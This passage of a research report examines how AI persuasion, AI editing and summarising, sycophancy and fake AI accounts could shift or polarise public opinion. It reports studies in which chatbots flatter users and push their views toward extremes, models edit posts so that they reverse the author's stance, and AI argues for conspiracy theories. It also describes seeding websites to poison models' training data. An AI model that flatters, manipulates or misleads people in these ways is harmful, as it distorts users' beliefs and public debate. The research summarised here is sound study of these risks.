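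In all these debates, each person heard both sides within minutes. A voter who hears one side in March and the other in October gets a different mixture, and someone who talks only to one party's chatbot is like the people with a single adviser.

### Unequal access to persuasive AI

Rivalry protects people from one-sided persuasion only if the rivals are roughly equal. In the two-elite model, A considers how far B can afford to move opinion, a distance called D. If persuasion costs B more, D is smaller and A can feel safe with a smaller majority.

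Differences between today's models are large enough to matter. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the most persuasive model moved people 18.7 percentage points and the least persuasive 11.8. If the cost of persuasion grows with the square of the number of people contacted, a rival using the weaker model would face about 2.5 times the cost. With k = 10 for A, B's k would be 25, and A would need to raise support only to 70%, rather than 82%, to stop B.

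The gap between campaigns with AI and campaigns that rely on volunteers is wider. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders, ordinary people moved opinion 4.7 points and the AI moved it 12.9. By the same reasoning, a rival limited to human persuaders could not overturn a majority above about 62%, even if each of its conversations cost no more than one of A's AI conversations.

As the rival gets weaker, the smallest safe majority approaches half. A ruler who may want to change policy later would prefer a majority close to that minimum, for the same reason that a dominant elite prefers an even split. Unequal access therefore produces a result much like the single-elite one, except that the ruler keeps public opinion just far enough from an even split that the opposition can't take advantage of it.

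Access to the models themselves may not stay unequal for long, because in the *Levers* study, extra training made a small open model as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. But rivals using the same chatbot could still get unequal results, because it can argue better for one side, as the models in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues did for two liberal policies.

Rival persuaders can copy a model more easily than they can build an audience. A company that owns a popular chatbot already has an audience, while a party has to pay for every conversation. The company could make the chatbot's answers favor one side, or sell access to one campaign and refuse another. An incumbent government with influence over such a company would have a similar advantage.

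Vargiu and Nai argue that the fundamental question is who controls this capacity to persuade. They expect that campaign rules will need to require disclosure when voters are talking to an AI, limit political outreach, and make developers be transparent about what they train their models to do. Disclosure alone would not reduce the advantage in reach held by the assistants people already use. Limits on outreach could increase that advantage if they applied to campaign chatbots but not to these assistants, because parties would lose their main way of countering a slanted assistant.

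## How AI editing and summaries shift opinion through social networks

AI can shift opinion without anyone talking to a persuasive chatbot, by editing the posts people write to each other or summarizing the posts they read. The slant in each post may be too small to notice, but because people influence one another, the same slant can reach a person many times through many friends.

### How opinions spread between people

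In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published what is now a standard model of social influence. Everyone has an original opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favor) and updates their current opinion in rounds:

new opinion = s × original opinion + (1 − s) × average current opinion of contacts

Here s is stubbornness, the weight a person keeps on their original opinion. Suppose two people with a stubbornness of 0.2 start with opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 and listen only to each other. They settle at 0.47 and 0.53. They never fully agree because each still gives a fifth of the weight to their original opinion, but their average stays at 0.5. In this model, conversation also narrows the spread of opinion in a larger population without moving the average, if everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them.

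Researchers have tested the model on small groups, book clubs and the negotiations over the 2015 Paris climate agreement. It leaves out people who move away from views they dislike, and it assumes that original opinions never change.

### What language models do to people's posts

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models preserve the opinion in a text when they edit it. Nine models edited human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and Donald Trump. They either improved a Twitter post or turned a one-sentence argument into a post, with instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning. Five text classifiers scored the opinion in each text from 0 to 1, before and after editing.

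Most models shifted posts in a consistent direction on most topics. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, made Twitter posts more favorable to every topic except atheism. Posts became more favorable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the bias may be a tendency toward approving language rather than a political lean.

The main analysis excludes edits that reversed a post's stance, since few users would publish them, but such edits were common on some topics. Gemma turned 61% of anti-feminist posts into texts that the classifiers scored as pro-feminist, but only 0.4% of pro-feminist posts into ones scored as anti-feminist. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. Some reversals look like missed sarcasm. One post mocked a warning about melting ice and included a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and a model rewrote it as a sincere call for climate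 action.

A model's stated opinions are a poor predictor of these biases, with a correlation of only 0.41. On atheism, for example, the models expressed favorable views when asked but tended to shift posts against it when editing.

No human readers checked the scores, and the classifiers make mistakes. On feminism, they identified the stance of human-written posts correctly 82% of the time. They also counted a post quoting the Ten Commandments as opposition to atheism, and a more cheerful version as stronger opposition. The direction of the biases is probably more reliable than their exact size.

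### How a small lean grows

Tsirtsis and colleagues add the AI to the Friedkin-Johnsen model as a step between speaker and reader. If someone's opinion is x, their contacts perceive it as

mx + (1 − m)v

where v is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it passes on unchanged, and m is the share of the original opinion that survives. Suppose m is 0.9, v is 0.7, stubbornness is 0.2 and the public's average opinion is 0.5. On average, the AI makes posts read as 0.52, a one-off bias of 0.02.

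In the first round, people give 80% of the weight to what they read, so the average rises by 0.016. In the second round, they write slightly more favorable posts, and the AI makes those more favorable still.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average opinion | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.055 | 0.057 |

The lasting shift is nearly three times the one-off bias. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion (20%), their contacts' actual opinions (72%) and the AI's neutral point (8%). Tsirtsis and colleagues call the AI an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes. The contacts mostly pass on what they have heard from others, so only the original opinions and the AI's neutral point determine the long-run average. With weights of 20 to 8, that average is 0.557.

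If everyone is equally stubborn and influence balances out as before, the formula is

lasting shift = one-off bias × (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

The table gives the lasting shift for other values of s and m, with the amplification factor in parentheses. The neutral point is still 0.7 and the original average is still 0.5.

| m | One-off bias | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
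| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.017 (8.3) | 0.008 (3.8) | 0.002 (1.0) |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.095 (4.7) | 0.057 (2.9) | 0.018 (0.9) |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.164 (1.6) | 0.133 (1.3) | 0.067 (0.7) |

The amplification factor is largest for the smallest leans, so a high factor doesn't by itself mean a large change in opinion. If people give half the weight to their original opinions, the network doesn't amplify the lean at all.

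The shift also persists only if the AI keeps favoring one side. If the AI became neutral, the shift would shrink by a fifth each round until the average was back at 0.5. Nobody knows how long a round lasts in real life, so we can't use the model to predict whether the shift would take weeks or years to build up or fade.

### One shared AI or two separate ones

The paper's formulas and simulations concern average opinion. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, use the same model to examine the spread of opinions. Suppose two equally large groups have average opinions of 0.3 and 0.7 and no contact with each other, with s at 0.2 and m at 0.9 as before. Without AI, the gap between their averages stays at 0.40.

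If both groups use the same AI, the gap narrows to 0.29, whatever the AI's neutral point is. With a neutral point of 0.7, the lower group rises to 0.41 while the upper group stays at 0.70. A biased AI can therefore reduce this measure of polarization by moving only one side.

If each group uses its own AI, with neutral points of 0.1 and 0.9, the groups drift to 0.24 and 0.76 and the gap between them widens to 0.51. The two-policy variance stays the same in both cases if nobody's opinion crosses 0.5.

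When the groups are in contact, these results change and begin to depend on whether the AI edits what people write or summarizes what they read. The table shows the gap between the groups' average opinions once opinions have settled.

| Influence that comes from the other group | No AI | One shared AI | Separate AIs edit posts | Separate AIs summarize posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
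| 10% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 50% (fully mixed) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

In a fully mixed network, everyone reads the same posts. An AI shared by two groups shifts their opinions equally, and separate editing tools only change the mix of posts that everyone reads. But if each group uses its own summarizing tool, the groups read different versions of the same posts and can drift apart even if they follow the same accounts. Summaries may therefore be a greater polarization risk than editing on platforms where people still see the other group's posts.

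A shared AI narrows the gap only because it pulls every post toward one point. But editing can also make posts more emphatic. In one of the paper's examples, a model raised a mildly feminist post from 0.70 to 0.97. If a shared AI instead increased every opinion's distance from 0.5 by a tenth, so that supporters and opponents both sounded more extreme, the gap between the separate groups would grow from 0.40 to 0.67. The paper's formal results exclude this case because they require m to be below 1.

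### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated the process on real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The main network, from Twitter, has about 81,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves estimated from Gemma's edits and let only some users adopt the AI.

In one set of simulations, about 60% of users initially opposed abortion and 40% favored it, with an average stubbornness of 0.3. Without AI, average opinion stayed on the opposing side. As more people used Gemma to edit their posts, the average became more favorable. Across topics, opinion generally moved further when the AI's bias was larger.

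With 60% of users editing their posts, the lasting shift reached 8.9 times the one-off bias, the highest ratio across many settings. In the simpler formula, a ratio that high requires people to give their original opinions about a tenth of the weight or less. The shift itself was largest when the public was almost evenly divided and the AI favored the slightly smaller side.

The simulations use real network links and real edited texts, but the opinions, the stubbornness and the amount of influence are assumptions. Simulated adopters use the AI for every post and accept every edit, whereas real users may reject edits that misrepresent them. Simulated readers also respond to an edited post as they would to a sincere one, but real readers may know the author's actual views or discount text that sounds like AI. Nobody has measured a shift in opinion across an actual network, and Tsirtsis and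 colleagues call for a large study on a live platform to do so.

LinkedIn offered such an editing feature for more than two years before dropping it in 2026. Data from that period might have shown whether its users' posts drifted in one direction, though not whether their opinions did.

### Why AI agents are poor stand-ins for people

These experiments cost much less to run on AI agents than on people, but the agents seem to follow different rules. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had groups of 20 agents discuss topics such as bitcoin, euthanasia and veganism for 80 rounds. They compared the results with the DeGroot model (the Friedkin-Johnsen model without stubbornness), in which everyone ends up at a weighted average of the starting opinions.

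The agents usually reached near-agreement, and did so about as fast as the theory predicts. But their starting opinions barely predicted what they would agree on. The DeGroot model correctly predicted whether the outcome would be "for," "neutral" or "against" 32% of the time, about the same as guessing. Groups that began strongly in favor of bitcoin could turn against it, while discussions of veganism drifted in its favor.

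*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that AI agents have biases unrelated to their initial opinions, which the Friedkin-Johnsen model doesn't capture. It adds a fixed bias to the equation, much like the invisible neighbor. A simulated society in which every agent runs on the same language model therefore has that model's bias built in from the start. If the agents' opinions converge, the cause may be their common training rather than their conversations.

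Other results may depend on details of the setup. Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of 100-agent societies in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*. Societies with more varied personalities had a wider spread of opinion but were less divided into separate camps, so two common measures of polarization moved in opposite directions. One of the measures also failed to replicate with a different family of models. A neutral control topic showed that the failure came from how the models answered questions rather than from a real disagreement. Bin Tareaf cites critics who found that reported group effects can vanish or reverse when researchers enforce basic design principles.

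These simulations are still useful for predicting what AI agents will do on social media. They can also suggest ideas to test in people, but they can't replace measurements of human stubbornness and influence.

### Grok's explanations of posts

To find out whether a platform can control the direction of the bias, Tsirtsis and colleagues studied "Explain this post," a feature on X in which the chatbot Grok gives users background on other people's posts. They sent 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from 2016, all still online, to Grok 4.1 Fast with the instructions X has published for the feature, and collected 1,170 claims from its responses. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, judged which side each claim supported.

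Grok was about 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 38 points. A majority of its claims about pro-life posts supported the post and 4% opposed it, compared with 35% and 10% for pro-choice posts.

The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Most of the bias came from a single guideline, the instruction to give truthful insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary." Without it, neither the extra support for pro-life posts nor the extra opposition to pro-choice posts was statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have intended this effect.

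The audit used old posts on one topic and sent them directly to the model rather than through X. It also measured what Grok wrote, not what readers came to believe. But it shows that one sentence of instructions can tilt the background information a platform gives its users. The tilt was in the opposite direction to the one the editing models had shown on abortion. People who rely on different platforms could therefore be in the same position as the two groups with separate AIs.

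### AI accounts that pose as citizens

AI can influence a social network by joining it as a fake citizen, as well as by editing or summarizing what real people say. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., 2025) describes swarms of AI accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate with each other, adapt to people's reactions and need little human oversight. By posting in different voices and liking each other's posts, they could make a fringe view look like a majority opinion.

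In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, such accounts are contacts whose opinion never changes, which is how *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) represents biased agents. They have the same effect as the invisible neighbor. If a tenth of what everyone reads comes from fake accounts with an opinion of 0.7, the average opinion moves from 0.5 to 0.557, as it did when an AI edited every post. If the accounts take the most extreme position, 1, the average moves to 0.64.

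These figures depend on the accounts reaching everyone. If only 1% of a well-mixed public reads them, and they make up a tenth of what those people read, the average moves to 0.502. This limited reach is closer to that of Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, where the main difficulty, as with other influence operations, was finding an audience. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

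Swarms might overcome it by joining communities and slowly gaining followers, which in the model gives them more weight in what people read. They could also send each community a different message. Opposing messages would push the groups apart, as separate AIs do, whereas a single message would pull them together around the swarm's position.

An influence operation could also target the AI that other people use. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently to get the articles into the training data of language models. If this worked, the operation would move the neutral point of a shared AI without needing human followers.

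For now, the threat from fully autonomous AI swarms is mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components are emerging, but that no one has shown such swarms to be in wide use. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond.

### What EU law covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that biased editing is legal in the European Union and that current laws are unlikely to prevent its harms. Much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already applies, although they describe it as not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the first bans took effect in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025 and most of the rest in August 2026. The rules for certain high-risk systems, including AI intended to influence how people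 vote, start in December 2027. They would probably not cover an ordinary editing tool because, as Tsirtsis and colleagues point out, it isn't intended to influence votes.

They also don't discuss the Act's ban on harmful manipulation, which has applied since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even if a company did not intend to manipulate anyone. The Commission's guidelines extend the rule on subliminal techniques to those that influence how people form opinions. To be banned, a technique must also substantially distort people's behavior and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which the guidelines describe as financial, physical or psychological. A slight lean in edited posts would probably not qualify, but a hidden campaign that caused serious harm might.

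Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that biased editing counts as a "systemic risk," which the developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce. But the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always consider. The definition covers "strategic distortion" of beliefs across large populations, especially when people can't reasonably detect it. That seems to include a company deliberately steering opinion through its AI, but not a bias that nobody planned.

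A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to civic debate and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues think it is unclear whether judges would count biased editing as such a risk, partly because nobody has shown that it changes opinions or votes. The law also gives approved researchers access to platform data, which could help them test whether it does. But enforcement is uncertain, and platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to fund an independent body that would arrange this access.

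## Whether everyday chatbots draw opinions together or apart

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use an ordinary one, not a campaign's bot or a secretly slanted assistant. If millions of people get similar answers from the same few models, their opinions could move closer together. But if chatbots tend to affirm their users' views, or people choose a chatbot whose answers fit their politics, ordinary use could push opinions apart.

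Whether a chatbot draws opinions together or apart depends on how its answers compare with each user's own view. Suppose each conversation moves people in the split town a tenth of the way toward the chatbot's answer. If everyone gets the answer 5, the camps move from 2 and 8 to 2.3 and 7.7. If everyone gets the answer 3, they move to 2.1 and 7.5, which lowers the average but narrows the gap by the same amount as an answer of 5. A chatbot that repeated each person's own view would leave the town unchanged. To widen the gap, its answers have to be more extreme than its users' views. For example, answering 1 to the first camp and 9 to the second would move them to 1.9 and 8.1.

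### Similar answers from a few models

Americans mostly use the same few chatbots. In February 2026, 44% of adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Microsoft's Copilot, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

Models from different companies also lean the same way on many issues. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied 43 models, asking them to answer 46 survey questions on policy as if they were American voters. Every model they placed on the scale fell on the Democratic side. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Much of this lean comes from post-training.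 In three model families, the versions without post-training were mostly near the political center, while the finished versions were close to strong Democrats. A company could therefore change its model's lean without retraining it from scratch.

The lean is weaker in ordinary conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and gave them to five newer models from other companies. Three AI judges then rated each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral.

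| Model | Liberal answers | Neutral answers | Conservative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 12.8% | 80.8% | 6.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.6% | 64.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.9% | 76.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.6% | 79.6% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.6% | 79.4% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.4% | 66.2% | 13.4% |

All six chatbots gave liberal answers more often than conservative ones, but most of their answers were neutral. Grok's average looks moderate because Grok leaned liberal on criminal justice and conservative on war and surveillance. The judges often disagreed about individual answers, so small differences in the table mean little.

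*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on issues in that year's Swedish election and found similar political profiles for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral. GPT differed mainly in being more neutral, and Grok in taking different positions on some proposals about migration, crime and gender. The answers tended to match the position of the largest party, the Social Democrats.

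In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (2026), a Financial Times analysis, John Burn-Murdoch concludes that all the major chatbots nudge people away from the most extreme positions. A critic in UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable." The analysis relied on existing survey answers, so it can show which way chatbots steer a conversation but not whether anyone's opinion moved that way.

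### Whether a model's lean changes its users' views

Aldahoul and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,523 Americans to test whether users adopt a model's lean. Each person considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before giving their view on a proposal, some talked for three minutes with a model that leaned strongly liberal or conservative on that topic. The researchers instructed some of these models to argue their side and others only to stay on topic.

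Models told to argue moved people 10.6 percentage points further toward their side than uninstructed models, which had an estimated effect of -0.2 points. The margin of error for that estimate is about -1.8 to +1.4 points, assuming odds convert to percentage points at the same rate as in the study's other results. A model's lean may be obvious when it has to answer "support" or "oppose" but hardly appear when it explains a proposal.

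This result is reassuring about bias, but it doesn't rule out other effects on the distribution of opinion. The experiment tested for movement toward the model's side, so if a chatbot made liberals more liberal and conservatives more conservative, the two shifts could cancel out in the average. A shift of one point per conversation would also be too small for the experiment to detect, and people who consult a chatbot every week could renew that shift each time.

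People change their answers after ordinary conversations with chatbots. In the *DeliberationBench* experiment, participants discussed policy proposals with one of six models, which had no instructions to take a side. Their ratings of national policies changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though some of that is probably inconsistent answering. Average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. The six models also had similar effects. These results are the best evidence that chatbots give people a common source of information, although a common source can shift average opinion without bringing people closer together.

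### Feedback that could freeze opinion

Users also influence models, because companies train new models on what people write and which answers they prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could make a whole population converge on a false belief and then hold it too firmly to change.

In one mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number. Each round, every person makes a new, imperfect measurement, tells the AI their current belief and hears its summary of everyone's beliefs. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it includes what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice, report the result to the AI, and count it again when it comes back in the next summary.

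Let n be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group ends up permanently wrong if

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, multiplying the number of people by the two weights gives 0.25. Each trip around the loop adds back a quarter of the previous amount, so the evidence counts about 1.33 times in total. New measurements can still correct mistakes. If both weights are 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after ten trips the oldest evidence counts nearly seven times as much as at the start. Early errors then grow faster than new measurements can correct them.

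The threshold looks easy to cross in a large population only because the AI is assumed to add up people's beliefs as if each were separate evidence. If it averaged them instead, λ₁ would be 1/n and the product would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person's view tends to fall as a group grows, and that forces outside the model, such as fact-checking, could prevent lock-in.

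They then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents that consulted an AI authority. In a discussion of Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, the agents began in two camps but held almost the same view after 200 rounds. However, the agents had instructions to trust the authority, and AI agents are poor stand-ins for people.

The evidence from real users is harder to interpret. In a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower, although in some cases variety increased over time. The drops could have occurred because new versions attracted different users or tasks, and a narrower range of requests doesn't mean people agree more about politics.

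In *Algorithmic Persuasion in Human–LLM Interactions*, Sarma and Rajan analyzed about 1.8 million exchanges from four collections, including the one used for the lock-in study. They found that individuals expressed more varied opinions, while opinion as a whole settled into fewer clusters. They describe this as a loss of diversity, but it could also be polarization, since the split town has fewer clusters than the scattered town but scores higher on the Esteban-Ray index.

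### Chatbots that agree with their users

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, is common in AI models. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law.

The clearest evidence that chatbots could push people apart is sycophancy's effect on political views. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots had this effect by presenting one-sided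 facts. Their praise and validation made the conversations more enjoyable but did not explain the change in views. This fits the split town, where a chatbot that only repeats people's views has no effect, but one that gives them new arguments for those views pushes the camps apart.

Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought they were unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Sycophancy is therefore a more durable influence than a campaign, because people seek it out and see no reason to be wary of it.

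*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how even a perfectly rational person can become overconfident when an AI chooses examples to fit what they already believe. Suppose someone guesses that a hidden rule allows only even numbers, when it allows any number. If the AI offers 4, 8 and 12, each example fits the guess, so the person becomes surer of it without getting any closer to the truth. In an experiment on guessing number rules, people who used an unmodified GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds, a similar increase to that of people whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses. The task wasn't political, but two people with opposite political views could each become surer of their own view in the same way.

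A chatbot can also infer someone's politics without being told. *AI Pandering* (2026) used AI-powered characters to talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The characters never stated their ideology, but the chatbots adjusted their answers to it. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored users' political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation.

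Memory features may lead chatbots to fit their answers to users' politics more often. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers stored typically Democratic or Republican opinions in ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked it about other topics. ChatGPT fitted its answers to the politics it inferred. When it had no information about the user, its answers were closest to those it gave left-leaning users. The similar answers that people get today may therefore be partly due to how little information chatbots have about them.

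A chatbot and a user can move toward agreement even when the chatbot starts on the opposing side. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Jiang, Guo and colleagues assigned 266 people to one of three groups and gave each person one of 50 controversial topics. One group read a statement against their view and could search the web. The other two groups spent at least ten minutes debating a chatbot instructed to oppose them, and in one of these groups the chatbot also had personal information about the participant.

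In one study, people debated a chatbot that had been instructed to disagree with them. Their opinions barely moved, but the chatbot's position shifted substantially toward theirs. Personalization increased both shifts. Participants and the chatbot were each most likely to change their stance when participants told personal stories. Much larger experiments have found that AI can change people's views considerably, so this smaller study can't show that debate doesn't work. But it suggests that an instruction to disagree may lose its effect during a long conversation, especially when the chatbot knows its user.

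Chatbots can reduce division when someone designs them to. The conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs and narrowed disagreement over Ukraine all depended on such instructions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 played a discussion partner with the values of one party and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. When disagreeing, it was instructed to correct people's common tendency to assume that their own side all thinks alike and to overestimate how extreme their opponents are. Challenging these expectations reduced polarization. An ordinary chatbot has no such goal, and Rathje's participants would probably have chosen a more agreeable chatbot than one that challenged them.

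### Choosing a congenial chatbot

People could also get different answers by choosing different chatbots. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The pattern held even when the researchers paid people for accurate answers. In the same experiment, 71% of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

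If companies then train each model on feedback from its own users, the models could diverge politically and attract even more one-sided audiences. Törnberg and colleagues tested the training step by training two copies of the same model, one on simulated feedback that was 90% Democratic and the other on simulated feedback that was 90% Republican. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the copies disagreed 41% of the time for a small Qwen model, 21% for GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral. In all 15 runs, the average difference between the copies matched the politics of their feedback. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies disagreed on only 3% to 4% of questions.

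Mixing in feedback from the whole population greatly reduced the differences between the copies. In a smaller test, they differed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, 16.9% when half of the feedback came from the whole population, and 3.8% when all of it did. A company with a politically mixed audience already gets roughly this kind of feedback without trying.

The biggest chatbots seem to have a politically mixed audience. According to *From "I've Heard of That" to "I Use It"*, by the market-research firm EMI Research Solutions, 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and chatbots ranked similarly across parties. Users seem more likely to divide by party among smaller rivals such as Grok and Claude. For most people, the greater risk is probably that one chatbot gives Democrats and Republicans different answers. When Törnberg and colleagues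 trained models to take account of a user's stated party, changing the party changed 19% to 24% of Mistral's answers but only 3% to 4% of Qwen's.

AI can also make the parties look further apart to everyone who reads the same source. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared 1,614 biographies of American politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians' biographies further left and the most conservative ones' further right. Readers might conclude that the parties have less in common, but the study measured only the text, not its effect on readers.

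### Whether truth has an advantage

Conversations with different chatbots could still bring people's opinions closer together if true claims were more persuasive than false ones. Someone whose chatbot promoted a falsehood would change their opinion less than someone whose chatbot corrected it, and over time both might end up with views close to the truth.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that 9/11 was an inside job, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories as false.

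The table shows the average change in belief and how far apart the two groups would have ended up if they had started from the same level.

| Model | AI argues for the theory | AI argues against it | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 25.7 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.3 |
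| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 41.4 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 39.4 |

Arguments for the true position were not consistently more persuasive on average, but they more often produced large changes in belief. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favor.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies but left its ability to debunk them largely intact. This was partly because it failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, often arguing against it instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than before. It could still mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, so an accuracy rule narrows the gap in belief between people who hear opposite sides but doesn't close it. Without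 being told to be accurate, GPT-5.2 mostly didn't follow instructions to promote conspiracies, and belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear arguments in favor. With a model like that, both groups would come to believe the conspiracies less.

Correction worked even better. After the first experiment, the AI told people in the promotion group that it had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 25.7 points to about 6.3. But these people were corrected immediately, by the same kind of source, which admitted the deception. A person who hears from only one agreeable chatbot may never get such a correction.

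AI arguments against false theories also affected what people were willing to share more than arguments for them did. After an AI argued against a theory, the share of people who said they would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who said they would post against it rose by 22. When an AI promoted a theory, the share who said they would post in support rose by no more than nine points with any model, an increase that could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about false claims in public. If so, false beliefs from private conversations may spread less easily to friends than corrections do.

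All the participants were undecided, so we don't know whether these results apply to committed believers. We also can't infer much from the results about disagreements over values, where an accurate chatbot could give each side true arguments for its own position.

### What has happened to spread and hostility

The most direct test of the two mechanisms is whether opinions are closer together after people talk to ordinary chatbots. In the *DeliberationBench* experiment, which measured opinion on a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation (SD) rose by 0.11 points on national policies and 0.10 on policies about AI. An increase of 0.11 would take the split town's SD from 3 to 3.11. Deliberative polls on the same questions had reduced the SD by 0.13 points. They had also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations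 did not narrow it.

These results are weak evidence that everyday chatbots draw opinions apart. The SD rose by a statistically significant amount, but not by significantly more than in a control group that talked to the chatbot about travel (p = 0.07). *DeliberationBench* suggests, but did not test, that sycophancy may be one explanation, since people in a deliberative poll face opponents who have no wish to please them.

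Political opinions may be moving apart while hostility falls. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum, comparing the three months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative, by enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their side. Comments also became less toxic and less hostile.

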